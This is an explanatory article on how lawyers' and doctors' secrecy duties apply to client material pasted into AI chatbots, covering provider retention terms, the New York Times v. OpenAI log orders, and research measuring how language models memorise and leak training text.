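# Professional secrecy and language models that memorise or leak client material

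## What do secrecy duties protect, and how can a language model endanger them?

Professional secrecy is the duty of lawyers, doctors, therapists, accountants and some other professionals not to disclose what they learn while serving a client or patient. Breaking it can be a crime in some countries, including Germany and France. In the United States, the usual consequences are professional discipline and a lawsuit. The practical purpose of the duty is to let people speak openly, because those who expect their adviser to repeat what they say hold things back and then get worse advice or care.

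Many of these professionals now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise files and draft letters. The model usually runs on another company's computers, so using it on a client's file means sending some or all of the file to that company, the provider.

In one imaginary case, a lawyer represents a woman who is suing her former employer and demanding $900,000. The lawyer pastes a memo into a chatbot that says she would settle for $400,000, and asks for a negotiating plan. In another, a family doctor asks a chatbot for a referral letter and pastes in a note with the patient's name and date of birth, which says he has relapsed into drinking and started an antidepressant. The memo is dangerous mainly if the employer's lawyer sees it, because knowing the woman's settlement figure could save the employer half a million dollars. It loses most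 of that value once the case settles. The note could interest an employer, an insurer or a spouse in a custody dispute, and it stays sensitive for as long as the patient lives.

### Four protections

The broadest protection is the duty of confidentiality. Most US states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rule for lawyers, and Minnesota's is broadly typical, though it has some exceptions of its own. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a lawyer may not knowingly reveal "information relating to the representation of a client". The official comment applies this to all such information, whatever its source, and to remarks that could lead a third person to discover it. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical case only if the listener is unlikely to identify the client, so deleting the names from a memo may not be enough.

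The rule allows a lawyer to disclose information if the client consents, and in some other cases, such as to prevent a death or obey a court order. The lawyer must also make "reasonable efforts" to prevent leaks. Whether efforts are reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards cost and how much they interfere with the work. A lawyer who makes reasonable efforts has not broken this part of the rule if a leak still happens. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512.

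Legal privilege is narrower. It is the client's right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from courts and opponents. In the leading American case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the drug company Upjohn had found suspect payments to employees of foreign governments, and its general counsel questioned staff about them. The tax authorities demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that privilege covered what staff had told the company's lawyers, because its purpose is to encourage frank talk with counsel. Privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so tax officials could still ask staff what had happened, and had already interviewed some 25 of them. In the settlement case, the employer's lawyer cannot make the client repeat what she told her own lawyer. He can ask what she earned and when she left, and she has to answer even if the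 memo contains the same facts.

Upjohn's general counsel had also written notes that went beyond the employees' answers. The US Supreme Court announced a separate protection for such material, called work product, in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) so that lawyers could prepare a case in some privacy. The federal version, in William & Mary's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can obtain these documents by showing a substantial need for them and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories from disclosure, and these make up nearly all of a memo on the lowest acceptable settlement.

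Courts differ on who holds work-product protection. In *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home, Inc* (2017), Judge James P. Jones followed precedent that assigns it to the attorney. In February 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan gave it to a plaintiff who had no attorney. The Michigan court also explained that this protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because voluntary disclosure to any outsider can waive privilege, while work-product protection survives unless the material goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one.

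Data-protection law regulates personal information, even when the organisation handling it has no professional relationship with the person concerned. The European Union has a general law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The United States has mostly sectoral laws, and the most relevant here is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). According to a summary by HHS, the US health department, the rule covers identifiable health information in any form held by health plans, health data clearinghouses, most health care providers, and their contractors, which the rule calls business associates. A clinic may use and disclose records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. The rule does not restrict de-identified information. To de-identify records, a clinic can either get a qualified statistician's formal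 determination or remove a specified list of identifiers. The second method is valid only if the clinic does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

| Protection | What it covers | Who holds it | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | All information relating to the work for the client, whatever its source | The client or patient | Disciplinary bodies; courts, in claims for damages; prosecutors in some countries | Informed consent, or an exception such as a court order. The duty outlasts the relationship |
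| Legal privilege | Confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice, but not the facts in them | The client | The judge before whom the client claims it | Waiver, usually by disclosure to an outsider |
| Work product (US) | Material for actual or expected litigation | The lawyer, the party or both | The judge in the case | Disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one; for some material, an opponent's substantial need |
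| Data-protection law (HIPAA as the example) | Identifiable health information in the hands of covered organisations and their contractors | The patient, who has rights of access and can authorise other uses | The Office for Civil Rights at HHS | De-identification; written authorisation lifts the limits for a particular use |

### Where the protections come apart

Legal privilege can survive a lawyer's disclosure of a client's secrets. In *Harold Sampson Children's Trust v. The Linda Gale Sampson 1979 Trust* (2004), a plaintiff in a family dispute over real estate had written papers for her lawyer that apparently set out her thoughts on liability, damages and strategy. The lawyer, an experienced litigator, read them, decided that they were not privileged and gave them to the other side without asking her. Her new counsel noticed the mistake and demanded the papers back. The Wisconsin Supreme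 Court held that only the client could waive the privilege, that she had not done so, and that the defendants had to return the papers.

Few clients can count on that result. McGuireWoods' *Does a Lawyer's Erroneous Production of Privileged Documents Waive the Privilege?* (2004) calls it a minority position, since courts elsewhere generally treat lawyers as agents who can waive privilege on the client's behalf. Wisconsin has kept it even after adopting a rule on inadvertent disclosure. An official note that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes with the rule says it is not meant to overrule *Sampson*.

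The *Harleysville* case is closer to what happens with online tools. An insurance investigator put a video of a fire scene in a folder on the file-sharing service Box and emailed the link to an anti-fraud organisation. Seven months later he used the same folder to send the insurer's whole claims file to its lawyers, without realising that the old link still worked. The opposing lawyers obtained the email by subpoena, followed the link and downloaded everything. A magistrate judge thought that the insurer had waived its protection by leaving the file on an open web page with no password. Jones disagreed, finding that the disclosure was inadvertent and the insurer's precautions were reasonable in the circumstances, so both privilege and work product protection survived.

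Jones decided the privilege question under Virginia law. The federal rule on accidental disclosure, which the University of Iowa reprints in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, uses a similar test: the disclosure was inadvertent, and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. But the rule covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. A lawyer who pastes a memo into a chatbot is probably doing neither, so she would have to rely on the less uniform law outside the rule.

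Plenty of confidential information was never privileged. McGuireWoods' *Decision Highlights the Difference Between the Ethics Duty of Confidentiality* gives the example of a client's whereabouts. A lawyer has to keep them confidential, but a Delaware federal court found in 2011 that privilege covers contact details only in exceptional cases, such as when the address is itself central to the advice. The D.C. Bar's professional rules call privileged material "confidences" and other confidential material "secrets". Canadian lawyers make the same distinction. The Canadian Bar Association's *Difference Between Privilege and Confidentiality* traces privilege to the common law and confidentiality to the code of conduct.

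The gap between confidentiality and privilege is widest for doctors' notes. Every doctor owes the patient confidentiality, and HIPAA also covers the note, but the federal courts have never recognised a common-law privilege for what patients tell physicians, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In a 2025 ruling, which Counsel Stack publishes as *Schmitz v. Asman*, a federal court held that HIPAA sets a procedure for using medical records in litigation and creates no right to withhold them. The U.S. Supreme Court did protect a patient's conversations with her therapist, and the therapist's notes, from compelled disclosure in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The same sentence about a patient's drinking may therefore be privileged in a therapist's notes but open to discovery in a family doctor's. State law can give patients more protection, and federal courts follow it in civil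 cases where state law decides the claim.

### How a language model handles text

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write a referral letter, for example, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the letter is finished. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, determine what the function computes.

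Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the model passages from a very large collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to each token that actually came next. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6 when the model gave the right token a 1% chance and about 0.1 when it gave 90%. Much of what lowers the penalty is general knowledge, such as grammar, the usual shape of a settlement letter, or the drugs that doctors prescribe for depression. Sometimes the weights also encode a particular passage, so that the model assigns its exact words an unusually high probability. This is called memorisation, and a common way to measure it is to give the model the opening of a training text and see whether it produces the rest. Fine-tuning is further training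 on a smaller, specialised collection, such as a law firm's own contracts.

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The lawyer's memo enters the model as part of the prompt, which is everything the model receives for one request: the product maker's standing instructions, the user's question, any pasted documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, and in current systems it can hold a thick case file. A chatbot appears to remember yesterday's conversation because the software around it stores the earlier messages, or notes on them, and adds them to the next prompt. This stored copy is ordinary saved text, and it is often a greater risk to a client's secret than a memory in the weights.

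Firms and clinics also use a technique called retrieval to connect models to their own files. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the prompt. The model can then quote a document it was never trained on. Whether a user can see the settlement memo now depends on which files the software may search for that user.

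### Four ways out

The simplest danger is that the provider keeps the material and somebody reads it. Copies of the memo may remain in the user's chat history, in logs that the provider keeps to detect abuse, and in backups, where an employee might open them or an intruder might steal them. Contracts provide much of the protection against this. Under HIPAA, a clinic that lets a contractor handle patient records on its behalf must bind the contractor in writing to specified safeguards. A doctor who pastes the note into a personal chatbot account normally has no such agreement with the provider.

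People tend to fear the training route most, and it takes the most steps. The provider, or a firm fine-tuning its own model, has to include the memo in the training data. The model has to memorise it, and someone has to write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it, which researchers call extraction. Even then, the employer's lawyer would need some reason to believe that the $400,000 figure was more than a guess, because a model asked what a plaintiff in such a case would accept may well give a plausible figure whether or not it was trained on the memo.

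A running system can also pass material from one user to another without being trained on it. A software fault might show one customer's conversation to another (cross-user leakage). Within a firm, a retrieval system might search every file for every lawyer, including a file the firm has promised to keep from some of them (cross-matter leakage). Whether cross-matter leakage breaches the duty depends on the client's instructions. Minnesota's rule lets colleagues in a firm share client information unless the client has confined it to particular lawyers. A forgotten permission exposed the claims file in *Harleysville* in much the same way.

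Finally, a court or agency can demand the material from the professional or the provider. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York allowed prosecutors in February 2026 to inspect a defendant's exchanges with a public AI service. The duty of confidentiality eventually gives way to such an order, but under a comment published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, lawyers should first raise every serious objection unless the client agrees otherwise. Congressional committees go further than the courts and have historically treated even attorney-client privilege as something they can choose whether to accept, according to the Congressional Research Service.

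The lawyer with the settlement memo can at least argue privilege and work product, but the doctor has fewer arguments available. Under HHS's *For Consumers* guidance on court orders and subpoenas, a clinic may hand over whatever a court order specifically describes. Before answering a subpoena that no judge has issued, the clinic should see evidence of reasonable efforts to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with the records. These conditions bind health plans, providers and their business associates, a group that generally does not include a chatbot company that has signed no agreement with the clinic.

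## What happens to client material after it is typed into an AI service?

When the family doctor pastes the patient's note into a chatbot and asks for a referral letter, the text travels to the provider encrypted. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* commits the company to standard encryption in transit and in storage. This protects the note from someone who taps the connection or steals a disk, but not from the provider, whose computers have to decrypt the text before the model can process it. A subcontractor may also handle the readable text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare decrypts requests that customers send to OpenAI's dedicated US and European addresses.

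### From processing to deletion

Copies of the note can last long after the model has written the letter. A chat product saves the conversation so that the doctor can return to it. The provider may also cache the prompt, which means saving the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the text, so that a second question about the same note takes less computation to answer. In OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, these numbers can stay on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also logs API prompts and answers to detect misuse. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

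Software scores conversations for signs of prohibited use, and the provider may keep flagged ones for years. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*), and the same periods apply to business customers (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). Defence lawyers and psychiatrists routinely write about violence, drugs and threats, so the software probably flags their material more often than most people's.

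According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI's staff can review chats that its software flags as possibly dangerous, and the company may contact the police if the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The man pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. He was typing on his own behalf, but a lawyer who pasted in a client's threatening messages might set off the same process. Minnesota's rule lets the lawyer decide whether to reveal a secret to prevent a death, but the provider's staff might make that decision first, knowing far less about the client.

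People also read chats to improve the models. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that Google's and OpenAI's policies both discussed this review. Google asked users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter confidential information, and by default kept reviewed chats for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting the account does little to protect the doctor's patient, whose name is in the text of the note. King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

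If the terms and the user's settings allow it, the provider may also select the conversation for training. Microsoft was the only company in the study that said it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training. That would give the patient some protection, although the rest of the note could still identify him.

The last stage is deletion. OpenAI promises in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) to remove a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. Anthropic makes a similar promise, with similar exceptions. Neither promise covers a model that has already learned from the chat. Anthropic tells users that their data will remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

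### Consumer and business terms

Whether a provider trains on a client's material depends largely on which version of the product the professional uses. King and colleagues at Stanford University studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They hand-coded 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, including privacy policies, the narrower policies linked from them, and help pages.

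The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. All six also appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google said it might train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded their contents. The researchers often had to look beyond a company's main privacy policy for these details, and they coded six documents for OpenAI alone.

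The study covers the companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices. Where a policy said that a company "may" use something for training, the researchers assumed that the company did so unless the policy ruled it out. That assumption is sensible for a professional deciding what to paste, but it could overstate how much the companies actually use.

Anthropic changed its terms while the study was under way. It had previously trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in, but in August 2025 it announced what King and colleagues describe as a switch to training unless the user opts out. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up window and gave them until 8 October 2025 to choose, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For users who allow training, the company extended retention to five years, and it says it may keep their data in its training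 pipelines in de-identified form for that long. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so a lawyer who reopened an old conversation to add a question could bring it under them.

Business customers get better terms than consumers. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it applies the same default to its other business products. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude enterprise customers' data from training. They call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default while consumers have to ask for it or cannot get it at all. Even on a business plan, users can easily trigger some exceptions by accident. If a user clicks Anthropic's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, for example, the company keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

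| Service | Trains on chats by default? | Usual retention | Notable exceptions | Source and date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons | OpenAI and King and colleagues, 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | No | The customer's administrator decides; up to 30 days after deletion | Legal requirements | OpenAI, 2025 |
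| OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Legal requirements; preventing harm | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training | 2 years for flagged chats; law; disputes | Anthropic, July 2026; King and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude for Work | Typically no | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged chats; law | Anthropic, June 2026; King and colleagues, 2025 |
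| Anthropic API | Typically no | Up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged chats; law; file storage under the customer's control | Anthropic, June 2026; King and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini (consumer) | Yes | 18 months, or 3 or 36 months if the user chooses | 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Copilot (consumer) | Yes, with an opt-out | Microsoft deletes chats periodically | Some data kept indefinitely | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

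King and colleagues write that Google offered Gemini users no clear way to opt out of training, but their summary table records one. A provider's terms on training can also affect whether a court treats a conversation as confidential enough for privilege.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts and answers after serving the request. OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that with this setting it never retains their prompts or its answers. Its developer documentation, as of November 2026, makes that claim with much more qualification.

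The setting is available only for the API, and only to customers OpenAI approves, so a lawyer with a personal ChatGPT subscription cannot switch it on. A firm may get it indirectly through legal software built on the API, but the setting governs only OpenAI's storage. The software company may keep its own copy of the settlement memo, and the firm has to ask about that separately.

Several API features store data even when the customer has zero retention. They include file storage, fine-tuning, batch processing and vector stores, which hold the searchable document collections used for retrieval. If a firm uploads its case files to an OpenAI vector store, they stay on OpenAI's systems until somebody deletes them. Even features eligible for zero retention can store some data briefly. Examples are the 24-hour prompt cache and a background mode that writes answers to disk for about ten minutes.

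OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the software detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under the zero-retention setting. A paediatrician's clinical photograph or an exhibit in an abuse prosecution could conceivably be flagged. When the model uses an outside service, such as another company's database, that company's retention policy applies to whatever it receives.

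OpenAI's abuse logs can contain prompts and answers, as well as data derived from them, such as classifier scores. Zero data retention keeps "customer content" out of the logs, but it is not obvious that this term covers the scores.

OpenAI can also withdraw the setting for particular models and customers after giving them written notice. In one version, called Safety Retention, it may store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In another, it stores content in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began previewing in August 2026. It lets OpenAI run automated safety checks while keeping zero retention,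 but the customer has to set up storage under its own control.

Despite these gaps, zero retention made a practical difference to some OpenAI customers in 2025, when a court ordered the company to stop deleting chats.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined it. The plaintiffs accused the companies of infringing copyright by training models on millions of articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it reproduced their work. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused their request to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had asked for deletion. OpenAI objected that these users had deliberately asked for their chats to be deleted and that many privacy laws gave them the right to do so.

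The news organisations asked again, and this time Wang granted their request. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, she noted that OpenAI still had not told her whether it would preserve and separate this material without a court order. She directed it to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses and governments. Wang denied its motion for reconsideration on 16 May, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete their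 chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, the Team plan for workplaces, and the ordinary API. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention were exempt. A small law firm's deleted chats on the Team plan therefore stayed on file, even though the firm was paying for a business product that OpenAI did not train on by default.

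Enterprise and zero-retention customers were exempt for different reasons. OpenAI stores Enterprise chats, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not apply to Enterprise customers. Another judge could decide differently. OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers from its zero-retention customers, so it had nothing to preserve. A court order overrides a promise to delete, and the terms usually include an exception saying so. A preservation order cannot cover material that a provider never stored, though it can cover the lawyer's own copy.

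The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named web domains, many of them news sites. If the lawyer in the settlement case had pasted her memo into a Plus account in New York that June and deleted it the same day, OpenAI would still have had to keep it after the order ended. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it was not giving the data to anyone at that time.

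### Twenty million conversations

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep chats, and separate orders required it to hand some over. The news organisations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only conversations relevant to the plaintiffs' articles, but the plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. The plaintiffs estimated that relevant conversations made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations, which would be roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

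Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample of chats. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with the protective order already in force, would not protect its users enough. She also cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge had ordered production of a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. In December, Wang refused to reconsider, reasoning that even chats unrelated to the news could be relevant because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

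In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) wrote that all parties agreed the conversations included confidential and "even privileged" information from people outside the lawsuit. It argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. De-identification would remove the woman's name from the settlement memo but might leave her job, the reason for her dismissal and the $400,000 figure, so someone who knew the case could recognise it.

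The news organisations' lawyers and experts were unlikely to know the case, and the protective order limited what they could do with the logs. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the safeguards that had satisfied Wang were the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order.

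OpenAI complied. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, its running account of the case, says that access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant. It also says the de-identification is intended to mask personal identifiers "and other private information". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's brief to Stein, which said that the process was not designed to remove private details that do not identify anyone. OpenAI wrote the brief to try to stop the handover and the web page to reassure its users, who had no obvious way to find out which description was more accurate.

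On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million ChatGPT logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as recently discovered and report that the parties had yet to discuss how to protect users' privacy when handing them over.

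In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its logs and training data (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the motion also accuses OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. These are one side's allegations, but a provider that risks sanctions for deleting chats has a reason to keep more of them, while a professional with client secrets would want it to keep fewer.

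Demands aimed at particular users are far smaller. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. For any one client, such a demand is probably more dangerous than having their material included among 20 million de-identified chats, because the people asking already know whose account they want to read.

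## How do language models memorise text, and how is it measured?

The chat logs in the *New York Times* case are ordinary files, which OpenAI can search, hand over or delete. If a provider trains on a chat, some of the text may also end up in the model's weights, where nobody can look it up directly. Researchers have to infer what a model has memorised from the probabilities it assigns and the text it produces, and they still disagree about what counts as evidence.

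### Why predicting the next word can store a passage

Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that came next. Suppose the settlement memo is in the training data and the model has reached the words "she would settle for". General knowledge of English and lawsuits is enough to predict a sum of money, but not which sum. If the model gives the right figure a probability of 1 in 1,000 (treating the figure as one token), the penalty is about 6.9, and learning more about employment law will never bring it near zero. Training can still lower the penalty by adjusting the weights so that the model gives this figure a high probability after this particular text.

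Each adjustment is small, and later adjustments for other text can undo it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that the effect can survive even in a tiny model. They took 5 megabytes of financial news, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and trained a model with about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole collection. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

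The researchers called this unintended memorisation because the number was useless for predicting financial news. They had stopped training when the model performed best on text outside its training data. That rules out overtraining, in which a model keeps learning its examples after it has stopped improving on other text. But training usually passes over a small collection several times, so the model was probably trained on the sentence more than once.

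### The standard test and what it misses

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction. They take 100 consecutive tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 37 words). The software picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each prompt has only one possible continuation. But a model may also have memorised plenty of text that nobody manages to extract, as Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

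The length of the match matters because each additional word multiplies the ways the text could have continued, so 37 matching words in a row are very unlikely to be a coincidence. A short sentence such as "Please find attached the signed agreement" could come from any law firm's files, or from somewhere else entirely. A standard confidentiality footer might also pass the test, but that would show only that the model had seen the footer somewhere.

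Greedy decoding misses much of what a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. The model's greedy output differs slightly from the book, so the standard test does not count the passage as memorised. But chat products normally draw each token at random according to its probability, and with that setting the model produces the exact passage about one time in seven.

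The probabilistic version of the test multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each of the 50 correct tokens. The product, q, is the chance that one try yields the whole passage. Researchers often count a passage as extractable if q is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it the model has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average (the geometric mean).

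Someone who can try repeatedly has better odds. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. By the same formula, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 tries, and a 99% chance about 4,600.

Those figures assume that the person knows the 50 tokens before the secret and can recognise the right answer. Researchers can compare each answer with the original, but the employer's lawyer would have up to 1,000 different continuations of the memo, perhaps one of them correct, without the original to check them against.

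Requiring an exact match also misses some leaks, since a model may reproduce a whole passage with one misplaced space. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore also counted continuations within five token edits of an exact match (inserting, deleting or replacing a token). They tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public.

| How the software generates the text | Exact match | Within five token edits |
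|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Random draws, q of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The share of passages counted as extractable is four times higher under the loosest test, which accepts near matches, than under the standard one. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so lucky guesses alone do not explain the increase. However, the test suits books and articles better than secrets. A memo reproduced with a misplaced comma still reveals the client's position, but a copy with $300,000 in place of $400,000 would also count as a near match, even though it conceals the figure.

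### Planted secrets

To measure whether a model has memorised a particular secret, researchers plant one. They generate a random number or phrase, called a canary after the birds that miners used to detect gas, and insert it into the training data. After training, they list every secret they could have planted in the same format and rank them by the probability that the model assigns to each. Carlini and colleagues defined the canary's exposure as

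exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted secret).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log2 of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log2 of its rank is zero, so its exposure is 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9. A number the model has not memorised at all typically ranks near the middle of the list, at about 500 millionth, with an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to reach the number by working down the list.

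In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. The trained model gave that number the highest probability of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. The other leading candidates were also close variants, as though the model had stored the number only approximately.

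The researchers also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Google used their method to limit memorisation in Smart Compose, which suggests phrases to people writing emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

Exposure is based on rank, so it does not measure the chance that a secret will appear in an answer. A number can rank first among a billion numbers while the model is still more likely to write something else entirely. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the result also depends heavily on how researchers plant the canary. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. Each canary was an email whose rewritten version contained a four-digit code, and the training penalty applied only to the rewritten version.

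When the rough email also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from there. Even after many repetitions in training, it could not recall the code when the prompt left it out. When the code was blacked out in the rough email, the model could lower its penalty only by linking the code to the sender and the rest of the message, and it could learn to recall the code reliably.

That is a problem for anyone who prepares professional records for fine-tuning. Suppose a clinic trains a model to turn doctors' notes into referral letters. If the clinic removes birth dates from the notes but overlooks them in the letters, it may teach the model to memorise the dates. The model could memorise less if the dates were left in both places, but the patients' details would then be in twice as many training records.

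A canary's exposure can also depend on the other canaries in the same training run. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, canary codes that appeared only twice had exposure well above the baseline when other codes appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. The total number of canary appearances also differed between the two designs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, a firm could plant canaries, measure low exposure and have a model that has memorised its real documents.

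### What raises the chance

Repetition has the best-documented effect on memorisation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often models reproduced the next 50 tokens of training text, grouped by how many times the passage occurred in the data. For the model Comma, the rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred once and 48.5% for those that occurred ten times or more, though the second figure is rough because it is based on only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.8%. Text evidently does not become unsafe at a fixed number of repetitions.

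The most repeated text in a professional's files, such as letterheads and standard clauses, is usually the least secret. Email chains are an exception, because each reply may quote the whole conversation. A settlement figure that a lawyer typed once could appear a dozen times by the end of a negotiation.

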